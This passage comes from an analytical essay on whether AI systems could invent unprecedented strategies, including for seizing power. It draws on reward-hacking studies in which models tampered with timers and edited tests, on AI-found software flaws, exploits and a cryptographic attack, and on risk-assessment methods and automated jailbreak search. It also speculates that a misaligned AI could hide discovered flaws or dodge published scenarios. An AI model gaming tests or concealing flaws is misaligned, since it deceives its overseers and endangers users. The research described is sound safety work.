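Tests of language models come closer to measuring a rate of cheating. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30 percent of 128 attempts on one set of programming and research tasks, but in fewer than 1 percent of 1,087 attempts on another. On the first set, the model could see the scoring code. When asked to make a program run faster, for example, it sometimes tampered with the timer. METR asked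 o3 ten times whether such conduct matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

METR had to recognise each cheat, so it might have missed unfamiliar ones. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, avoids most of this problem. It gives a model a programming task whose tests contradict the written instructions. An honest solution must fail the tests, so every pass is a cheat, even if the method is new. On one version of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time.

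The models cheated in ways that a dishonest programmer might, such as editing the tests or writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. Volkswagen's engineers did much the same with their emissions software. The 76 percent rate comes from 2025 models on tasks they could pass only by cheating, so it doesn't show how often models cheat in ordinary work. The experiment's design matters more than the rate, because it would have counted an unprecedented method if a model had used one.

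Language models may also be less inventive than game-playing programs because they tend to produce similar ideas. Youngblood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Every idea was different when people worked without help, but 94 percent of the ideas produced with ChatGPT shared overlapping concepts, and nine people separately named their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another experiment, models searching by themselves settled on a single strategy in 99 percent of rounds.

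### New at which level

Sorting these cases by level of description takes judgement, and experts in each game might dispute some of the results.

| Case | Familiar part | New part | Level of the new part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | The shoulder hit | Playing it on the fifth line | Technique |
| AlphaGo Zero's corners | Standard corner sequences | Its own variations | Technique |
| Libratus's bets | Betting everything | Doing so with a careful mix of strong hands and bluffs | Technique |
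| Diplodocus's Germany | Fleets and a trusted neighbour | Making Germany an early naval power | Method, within the game |
| M-FOS's extortion | The whole strategy, by 2022 | One more use of it | Instance |
| The attack on KataGo | Surrounding stones | Inviting a ring in order to exploit a blind spot | Method |
| Hide-and-seek | Getting over a barrier | Riding a box while pushing it | Method |
| The evolved circuit | Radio reception | Using it to pass a test for generating a signal | Method |
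| The *NetHack* agent | Fooling an examiner | Doing so by hallucinating the goal | Technique |

None of the cases is new in function, but the experiments could hardly have produced one that was, because the researchers chose the function when they chose the reward. For example, an agent rewarded only for winning at poker will not take up something else.

The new methods mostly appear where the rules differ from those people live under, such as in a simulator with faulty physics or against an opponent with an inhuman blind spot. People have never ridden boxes through the air, so the human record doesn't include it. Much of what a misaligned AI would have to deal with, including software, automated monitors and other AI systems, also follows different rules. The human record is likely to be a better guide to methods for dealing with soldiers and officials, who live under the usual human rules.

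Even the strange cases have human precedents if they are described more broadly. People have always exploited gaps between a rule's wording and its author's intent, as they do with tax law. But the researchers in these experiments expected loopholes and still missed them.

### What seizures of power lack

Strategies are easier to discover in these experiments than they would be in politics because the rules are exact, a program can easily try again, and a clear score shows at once whether an attempt worked.

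AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about 29 million games in 40 days, but coups are too rare for any AI to learn to overthrow governments through repeated real attempts. Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in 61 years, or about seven and a half a year. At that rate, 29 million attempts would take nearly four million years.

An AI could practise in a simulation, but it would learn what works in the simulation, which might not work in reality. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one neural network to imitate the shooting game *Doom* and another to play inside the imitation. The second network found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing. This exploited an error in the imitation and would have failed in the real game. Simulated generals would contain many more errors, and an AI could not discover them without testing its plan on real generals.

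Strategies learned in a simulation do carry over to the real world when the simulation is accurate. DeepMind trained a program in a simulator to control the superheated gas in an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. On the real machine, the program kept the gas stable by using magnetic coils that engineers had intended for another purpose. The physicists asked the team never to do it again because the strain might have broken the reactor. Physicists can write down the equations for such a gas, but nobody can do so for an officer's decision about which side to join, which depends on what the officer believes others will do.

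Success is also harder to score in politics than in games. A usurper may not know for years whether a bribe or a rumour helped, and by then many other things have changed. Similarly, Dharna and colleagues argue that AI's surprising successes in science have so far depended on well-chosen problems and strong checks that separate real discoveries from errors.

These differences are reasons to expect fewer unfamiliar strategies in a seizure of power than in a game, but they apply more to some parts of a seizure than to others. An AI could rehearse an attack on a program thousands of times on its own copy, and it could test messages on millions of users and measure their replies. It couldn't practice winning over a particular general or judging the right day to act in the same way, so for those tasks it would have to rely much more on written accounts of people who tried.

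## Results in software security, cryptography and mathematics

AlphaGo Zero developed its strategies without seeing any human games, but language models learn from human writing, which might keep their ideas close to what people have already written. The frauds and intrusions that language models have taken part in can't settle whether it does, because people planned most of them. Software security, cryptography and mathematics provide better evidence. Experts in these fields keep public records of known flaws, attacks and unsolved problems, so it is fairly easy to check whether an AI's result is new.

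### New flaws, new kinds of flaw and new attacks

MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public classification of the mistakes that make software vulnerable. It has more than 900 entries, from very general to very specific. A companion list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives a number to each reported flaw in a particular product. For example, if a programmer forgets to check that incoming data fits in the memory set aside for it, the reported flaw gets its own CVE number and is classified under one of CWE's entries for buffer overflows, which cover all mistakes of that kind.

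A new software flaw is usually an instance of a known type of mistake. A worm that spread through the early internet in 1988 exploited a buffer overflow, and programmers still make that error.

New kinds of flaw are much rarer than new examples of known kinds. In January 2018 researchers revealed that many processors could leak secrets when they worked ahead on instructions they might not need. MITRE's list of software and hardware weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), had no specific entry for this, and MITRE later added some.

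A new attack technique can make old flaws more dangerous. By the 2000s, many systems prevented attackers from running code they had inserted into memory. In 2007, the computer scientist Hovav Shacham described how attackers could get around this defense by using the same buffer overflows as before to run pieces of existing code in a new order.

Each of these calls for a different defence. A patch removes one flaw. A programming language such as Rust prevents some whole kinds of memory error, including errors nobody has found yet, but may not help against a kind of flaw its designers never considered. Among the levels of description, a new flaw is a new instance, a new way of attacking is a new technique, and a new kind of flaw may open up a new method.

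CWE's broadest entries, such as "Improper Access Control", could cover a huge range of flaws, and some of ATT&CK's entries are similarly broad for attacks. Asking whether a flaw fits one of the specific entries is therefore more informative.

### Old mistakes that everyone had missed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the model that attacked a real software project during AISI's test. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asking the model, in a single paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to test its guesses. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy a different file, starting with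 those the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then filtered out reports that were wrong or trivial.

The researchers wanted flaws that nobody had reported, because a model might remember the known ones. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. It can't have recalled a flaw that nobody had described, but it had surely read a great deal about the same kind of mistake in other programs.

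Carlini and colleagues describe four of the new flaws individually. They do not give CWE entries, but their descriptions match familiar ones.

| Software | Age of the flaw | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | A number too large for its format, leading to use of an empty memory address |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Buffer overflow |
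| FFmpeg, which many services use to process video | 16 years | Writing outside the allotted memory |
| An unnamed program that runs virtual machines | Not stated | Writing outside the allotted memory |

The flaws had survived years of expert review and, in FFmpeg's case, heavy automatic testing with generated video files. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the oldest flaw cost less than $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

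Later accounts are similar. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) reports that a newer Anthropic model combined four flaws in the Chrome browser so that a web page could run programs on a visitor's computer. The report identifies the type of mistake behind three of the flaws, and all three types are decades old. Google had fixed the flaws before Anthropic published.

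That makes seven out of seven, but the sample is small and unusual. In April, software makers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and Carlini and colleagues kept the rest secret so that criminals could not use them. They write that, across the whole collection, the techniques the model used are well understood, and only the particular flaws and the ways it combined them were new. They add that most human attackers don't invent techniques either.

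The search also favoured familiar kinds of flaw. The researchers concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically, and no such tool exists for a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of. Mythos Preview found many logic errors, in which a program breaks its designers' rules, for example by letting people log in without a password. Logic errors are harder to confirm, but CWE has covered them for years too.

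In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla's security team reports fixing 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. The team says an elite human researcher could have found any of them. It also doubts that future models will discover entirely new forms of vulnerability. It argues that people design software like Firefox in separate parts so that they can reason about whether each part is correct, which keeps the program within human understanding.

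The processor leaks of 2018 are a good reason to doubt this. People had also designed those chips in separate parts, and each part worked as intended, but the way the parts interacted caused the leak. Nobody published the flaw for about two decades. Experts may also easily understand a flaw once they see it, even if they would never have looked there, as happened with the best route in the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues. Mozilla itself notes that AI-written code could become too complex for people to follow. Mozilla's argument would then no longer apply, and unfamiliar kinds of flaw would be more likely.

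### From a flaw to a working attack

To use a software flaw to do something forbidden, someone has to build a program called an exploit. In the April tests, Carlini and colleagues gave models a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked for working exploits, in a setup that lacked some of the browser's usual defences. They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash at each on a five-step scale.

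*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) added results from two academic tests. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws, now fixed, in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A program scores each attempt on 16 abilities, up to running any code the attacker chooses. ExploitGym contains 898 fixed flaws in several kinds of software. A model has two hours to break in and retrieve a secret string.

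| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs: crashes on the two mildest steps | About 250–275 | 595 |
| Open-source programs: complete control | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: flaws that let the model run any code | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| ExploitGym: break-ins through the intended flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
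| ExploitGym: break-ins by any route | 36 of 898 | 226 of 898 |

The last two rows are especially relevant to coverage. In 69 of its 226 successes (31 percent), Mythos Preview got in through a different flaw from the one the testers had chosen. The weaker Opus 4.6 did so in 21 of 36 (58 percent). Counting only the intended route would have underestimated both models, just as the blackmail tests would underestimate a model that chose some other way to stay in operation.

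These flaws were already public, so the models might have remembered some of the exploits. A third test avoided this by using 12 thefts reported after the models' training data ended. The thefts were from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In a simulation, Mythos Preview carried out all 12 and took about $35 million, around $15 million more than the next-best model.

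One of the ExploitBench exploits came close to a new technique. Earlier public exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the test, had once privately discussed the same approach with another expert. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that the two "quickly dismissed" it as too complex and that no public information about it existed. The model must therefore have worked it out itself, although two people had done so before. Similarly, poker players knew about enormous bets before Libratus made them, but thought they were not worth trying. Experts can rule out a strategy because it would take people too much work, but that work may not be an obstacle for a machine.

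In *Can AI do novel security research?*, James Kettle, director of research at the security company PortSwigger, describes an autonomous system that searched for new ways to make two web servers differ on where one request ends and the next begins. Risky Business, a security podcast, reports that the system generated and tested tens of thousands of possible techniques and found some that Kettle hadn't thought of. Kettle says they worked against live bank and government systems.

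This is good evidence that AI can invent attack techniques, although PortSwigger sells security tools and has an interest in the result. The underlying kind of flaw has been public since 2005 and has its own CWE entry. Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, adds that Kettle built his own research process into the system after working on the same family of attacks for four years. Kettle chose where to look and how to judge the results, and the system generated far more ideas than a person could test. None of these accounts documents a new kind of flaw.

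### More ability or more effort

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview's results show a sudden change in what AI can do. It reaches a different conclusion about exploiting software flaws than about finding them.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen security tests into one index. Most of the tests measure exploitation. Models had improved on the index at a steady rate since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI calls this a major advance.

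The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. The security company AISLE reported that even some small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result only partly supports the idea that earlier models could have found these flaws.

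Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provides a better comparison because its maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in this area may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

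In November, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and built an exploit for each. Every exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, and each cost only about $1,280. Gaining extra privileges is one of the oldest aims in hacking, but probably no human team has built so many such exploits in one project. An upper limit based on what human teams had done would therefore have been much too low.

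### Halving the strength of HAWK

The flaws described so far are programmers' mistakes, but a model has also found a weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme called HAWK. HAWK produces digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the right sender and that nobody has changed it. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's designers included researchers in Leiden and at a Dutch national research institute.

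HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signatures in use today. In 2022 NIST, which sets American standards for cryptography, asked for schemes of this kind. HAWK passed two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports the results of a company researcher's work on HAWK using Mythos Preview.

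HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The public key describes a simple grid in a disguised form, and only the holder of the private key knows how to undo the disguise. Some grids have symmetries. A square grid, for example, looks the same after a 90-degree turn. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a suitable symmetry in HAWK's grid could attack the scheme, but they hadn't shown whether anyone could find one efficiently.

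Mythos Preview found one. Several copies of the model read the published research, tried out ideas and ran calculations. One copy gave up on the crucial idea too early. A second copy found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped with things like how to keep track of ideas. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

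Experts had expected an attack on the smallest version of HAWK to take about 2⁶⁴ steps. The new attack needs about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but the designers would have to double the size of the keys to restore the promised security. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so larger keys would remove much of the reason for using it. According to PostQuantum.com, a site that covers the field, the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack.

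The attack was a new discovery built from existing ideas. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on a cryptographer's blog, says that the attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" and instead applies well-known tools more thoroughly than people had. Earlier work had already shown what an attacker should look for. This fits the idea that a model trained on human text can go beyond that text by recombining what it has read.

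HAWK's survival for two years was also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Few people study such schemes closely, and nobody has counted the hours experts spent on HAWK. Human researchers had broken other candidates late in the process. In 2022, two researchers broke one called SIKE in about an hour on a laptop, using a theorem from 1997. A planner who knew that history would not have been very surprised by the attack on HAWK, but could hardly have predicted the symmetry that made it possible.

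### A problem the model thought was hopeless

Anthropic's second result concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic. The version studied scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers study variants with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full version has. Mythos Preview found an attack on a 7-round variant that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack. It has no practical use, because the victim would first have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

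At first the model made no serious attempt, replying that it had found nothing because AES is the most-studied cipher of its type. A researcher told it that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need encouragement. The model then rewrote its own instructions to look for genuinely new ideas. Over the next three days it drifted towards easy attacks and asked to switch to another cipher, and the researcher sent three short messages telling it to keep going. It then found the main idea, a calculation that removes the attacker's need to guess among 256 possibilities. This is a new technique within a family of attacks that people had been improving for years.

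The model probably learned its pessimism from cryptographers, who have been writing for 25 years about how well AES resists attack. PentesterLab's (2026) review of Kettle's work highlights his similar observation that giving a model more background can make it less creative, because it then stays too close to known techniques.

In these two cases, human writing seems to have limited what the models attempted more than what they could find. This limit is weak, because a few sentences from someone who wasn't a cryptography expert were enough to overcome it. A misaligned AI might give up just as easily, but developers reward models for persisting with hard problems, which could teach them to overcome the limit without help.

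### Proofs that people had not yet understood

AI models' results in mathematics during 2026 are strong evidence that training on human text does not prevent real invention. If it did, we would expect models to do worst on famous problems that human ideas had failed to solve.

In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and reports that it brought in ideas from a distant field. Human mathematicians improved on the result substantially within weeks. Like the attack on HAWK, the proof recombined ideas, but these ideas were much less closely related.

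On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which a player gives each object one of several colours. Each rule links two objects, so that the colour of one determines what the other's should be. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because the player can try each colour for one object and follow the rules from there. The conjecture states that finding a good colouring becomes hard when even a few rules must fail. Specifically, with enough colours, it is hard to tell a puzzle in which some colouring obeys 99 percent of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than 1 percent. This task is as hard as a large family of problems that experts believe no efficient method can solve.

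The result has consequences for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the maximum. The proof implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is as hard as solving that same family of problems.

Proofs of this type often rely on a code that turns each possible answer into a long string, so that a checker can catch most false answers by looking at only a few places in the string. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages about the new proof from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which was neither of the two standard ones and came from a strange construction that builds on itself.

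Moshkovitz is unusually well placed to judge this, but was writing on the first evening, about a paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help. Later readers may find that the code resembles something older. Moshkovitz also thinks a proof using a more natural code may exist, in which case people might have solved the problem without such a strange one. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof, so human work on the problem had not stalled.

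Moshkovitz describes the code as a new technique within a familiar method of proof. It is also the best evidence so far that a language model can produce something that its training text does not contain, even in pieces. Other results from the same release also support this. One is a faster method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Aaronson describes its approach as completely different from the one behind earlier records.

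The proof came with a version that the program Lean can check step by step, so people could be confident that the result was right before more than a few people understood why. This is close to Arbital's example of the eleventh-century reader with a sketch of an air conditioner. The experts knew what the proof was for and could confirm that it worked, but they couldn't follow the design. Unlike that reader, they could question another AI about it. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model for a central claim, it assembled an answer from statements scattered through the paper.

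Some of the results also contradicted what experts expected. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer with access to the right reference table could efficiently carry out any quantum operation. It can, which Aaronson calls "the opposite of what most of us expected". Another result breaks a speed barrier for the Fourier transform, a basic calculation in signal processing, that had stood since the 1960s. The gain is far too small to matter in practice, but a barrier that stands for decades can easily be mistaken for a law. An upper limit on a misaligned AI is much safer to rely on if it has been derived, as the limit for heat engines has, than if it depends only on nobody having done better.

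A surprising result from one AI system may soon be within reach of others. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture states that the permanent, a formula for tables of numbers, cannot be computed efficiently using only addition and multiplication. The two proofs give different lower limits on the work required, so the models probably did not use exactly the same argument.

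### Quick checks and targets that stay still

As in games, success in these fields is unusually easy to recognise. An exploit either gives access to the computer or fails, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. The same model produced Anthropic's two cryptography results at about the same cost, but one was much harder to check. Anyone could check the attack on HAWK by running it against a weakened version for a few hours, but the attack on AES was impossible to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month confirming an idea that the model had found in a week.

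*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that models are even better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones. In mathematics, a checker rejects the false ones. A misaligned AI planning to win over an army would have no such checker, and might reveal itself by acting on a false idea.

The targets also did not change in response to the attempts. A theorem stays the same while someone tries to prove it, and the exploit tests used fixed versions of programs that nobody was defending. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

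Fixed defences stopped Mythos Preview in some cases. It found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could reach over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of protection. By October, however, a newer Anthropic model had built an exploit that could take over some Linux servers remotely, without logging in. Carlini and colleagues had warned in April that protections which only make an attack tedious would lose much of their value against a model, while real barriers would keep theirs.

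Defenders in these fields usually adapt only after someone tells them about a flaw. Mozilla fixed the flaws in Firefox, and HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme. Each discovery lost most of its value to an attacker when the finders disclosed it. A misaligned AI would have good reason to keep such a discovery secret, as intelligence agencies have done. The US National Security Agency reportedly used one flaw in Windows for more than five years before hackers leaked the tool that exploited it in 2017. If an AI kept a flaw secret, defenders would have nothing to adapt to until it acted.

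## Methods for covering strategies without precedent

A list of past attacks can't include one that nobody has tried, so analysts also invent scenarios, examine how a system could fail, search for failures automatically, and look for things that any plan would need. These methods are older than modern AI, and most of the evidence about them comes from other fields. In one well-documented counterterrorism failure, officials had already thought of the attack that surprised them.

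### What officials had imagined before 11 September

Nineteen al-Qaeda members hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001 and flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and called the failure of imagination the most important.

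The Commission's own report describes several people who had thought of using an airliner as a weapon before the September 11 attacks, though people often assume that nobody had. In 1994 Algerian hijackers seized an Air France plane and may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a plotter arrested in the Philippines talked about flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

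In 1999, aviation security analysts considered suicide hijackings but judged them unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Hijackings and suicide bombings both had many precedents, but the analysts expected future hijackers to want what earlier ones had wanted.

The Commission describes a routine for avoiding surprise attacks that the US government developed in the decades after Pearl Harbor:

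1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify signs that the most dangerous kinds of attack are being prepared.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs.
4. Build defences against the most dangerous attacks, or at least ways to get an earlier warning.

The 9/11 Commission Report concludes that the US government's methods for detecting and warning of surprise attacks did not fail before 2001 but "were not really tried". Anyone who had analysed how an airliner could be used as a weapon would soon have seen that the attackers needed a pilot who could fly a large jet and was willing to die, so flight training was a sign to look for. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, but nobody connected this with a plan to crash airliners.

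The Commission was writing in hindsight, which makes the right sign look more obvious than it was. Officials in 2001 would also have had to follow up many other scenarios, and most foreign flight students were harmless. Still, the case shows that listing a strategy does little good unless someone works out what it would require and looks for that. The Commission recommended making imagination a routine part of government work.

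### Writing disasters and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes such a routine for AI. The routine is meant to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. It is modelled on a 2024 exercise in which the US Treasury asked American insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind.

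The procedure for AI has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a company, a charity or part of a government, writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, who estimate risks for insurers, judges how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have actually happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and real events.
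5. It publishes the story and the new total.
6. It writes another story and starts again.

The most useful stories include a point at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. Defenders can work on that point even if they don't trust the story's estimated probability.

In the simplest model, an event's expected annual loss is its annual frequency times its average cost. Suppose real AI incidents cost $300 million a year on average. An agency then writes a scenario about a new kind of disaster, which underwriters expect once in 100 years at a cost of $50 billion. This adds $500 million a year, for a total of $800 million. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios, and has a 20 percent chance of thinking of this disaster anyway, would estimate $400 million on average, half as much.

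This shortfall is an error only if the underwriters are roughly right. If they have overestimated the frequency tenfold, the true total is $350 million and the analyst without scenarios is closer. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that frightening stories may inflate estimates, so they keep the writers and the underwriters separate. The underwriters can then judge each story sceptically and, if appropriate, give it a probability close to zero. The Treasury's exercise provides little evidence that this would work, because it mainly asked insurers how much they would lose, which is easier to estimate than how often terrorists will set off such a bomb.

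Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those known only to God. Each new scenario can move an event from the third group to the second. The published total leaves out events that no one has imagined, and the method offers no way to estimate how much they would add. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not imagined.

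A misaligned AI makes this worse because it could read the published stories and choose a different strategy. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the stories secret, though this would make it harder for organisations to share what they have learned. Their paper is a mathematical argument and includes no trial of the procedure. They say the best way to find out whether the procedure is useful is to try it.

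### Starting from the system

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations can't wait for enough meltdowns to calculate a rate, so they use probabilistic risk assessment. They break a possible disaster into smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. They can work backwards from a meltdown to the failures that could cause it, or forwards from a broken pipe to its possible consequences.

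The first large study of this kind, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, identified an important kind of accident more reliably than it estimated the chance of one. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. In 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. But reviewers had concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated how uncertain its probabilities were.

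In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why probabilistic risk assessment doesn't transfer easily to AI. Engineers know how the parts of a power station fit together, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. A capable model might also discover new ways to fail. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a model to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

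Their version starts with the AI system instead of a list of incidents. Assessors review its capabilities, specialist knowledge, what its tools and permissions let it do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask how it could lead to harm, alone or in combination with others, and trace the steps forward to the harm and backward from it. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. The results go into a report card for the people who decide what to do with the system.

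Assessors can identify a danger that has no precedent by asking what a new ability makes possible before anyone has misused it. Their probability estimates still depend heavily on assumptions. Suppose an AI would have to get past three safeguards, and assessors judge that each has between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all three fail is between one in a million and one in a thousand. If one skill defeats all three, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

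*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models treat the quantities they combine as independent, an assumption that can rarely be justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Estimating the connection between each pair of quantities quickly becomes impractical, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

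### Prompts for the imagination

Older engineering methods give assessors words to help them think of failures. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. Engineers at a chemical plant might ask what would happen if a pipe had no flow, or more pressure than intended.

Planners could apply the same words to a human conspiracy. "More" people could mean thousands of copies of one AI model, "no" recruitment could mean members who already share a goal, and "less" time could mean a plot that is over before anyone can meet to discuss it. An official in 1990 might have come up with the idea of many copies this way without knowing how an AI would make them. The method still depends on choosing the right features to vary and recognising which of the resulting combinations are dangerous.

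*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cautions that engineers developed such techniques for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. It lists identifying events "with no historical precedent" among the field's unsolved problems. Databases of AI incidents help only a little, because reporting is voluntary and may favour incidents that attract attention over the most likely or most harmful ones. Lists of risks also take a long time to write and can look more complete than they are.

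A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks, so a convincing one may create a false sense of security. Developers can partly address this with a safety margin, which means acting before the estimated risk reaches the highest acceptable level. European guidance asks AI developers for such a margin, but their safety frameworks often lack one, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Even with a margin, nobody can calculate how large it must be to cover unidentified risks.

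Jackson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about numerical models. If a model's scenarios represent only part of the danger, its total may be a lower bound on the real risk. Such a figure can help people choose between two defences by comparing how they perform against the known scenarios, but it can't show that a system is safe. No agreed standard exists for when a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, which has the best lists.

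Some researchers ask language models to play the part of experts, since human experts are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues report that the models' estimates sometimes agree closely with people's, but warn that this method is circular when the estimates concern the dangers of similar AI systems. The models were trained on the same human record that the analysts are trying to look beyond, and a misaligned model might have a reason to understate a danger.

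### Searching automatically

Programs can also search for failures, and try far more possibilities than a human team. Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for messages that cause a language model to give unsafe answers. It keeps them in a grid, sorted by the kind of harm they involve and the style in which they approach the model. The search repeats four steps:

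1. The program picks a message from the grid.
2. A language model rewrites it to suit another square.
3. The program sends the new message to the model under test.
4. An evaluator scores the answer, and the program keeps the new message if it does better than the one already in that square.

The grid forces the search to keep looking for different weaknesses, whereas an ordinary search might find one and keep producing variations on it. Samvelyan and colleagues found hundreds of messages that worked, and training a model on them made the model safer.

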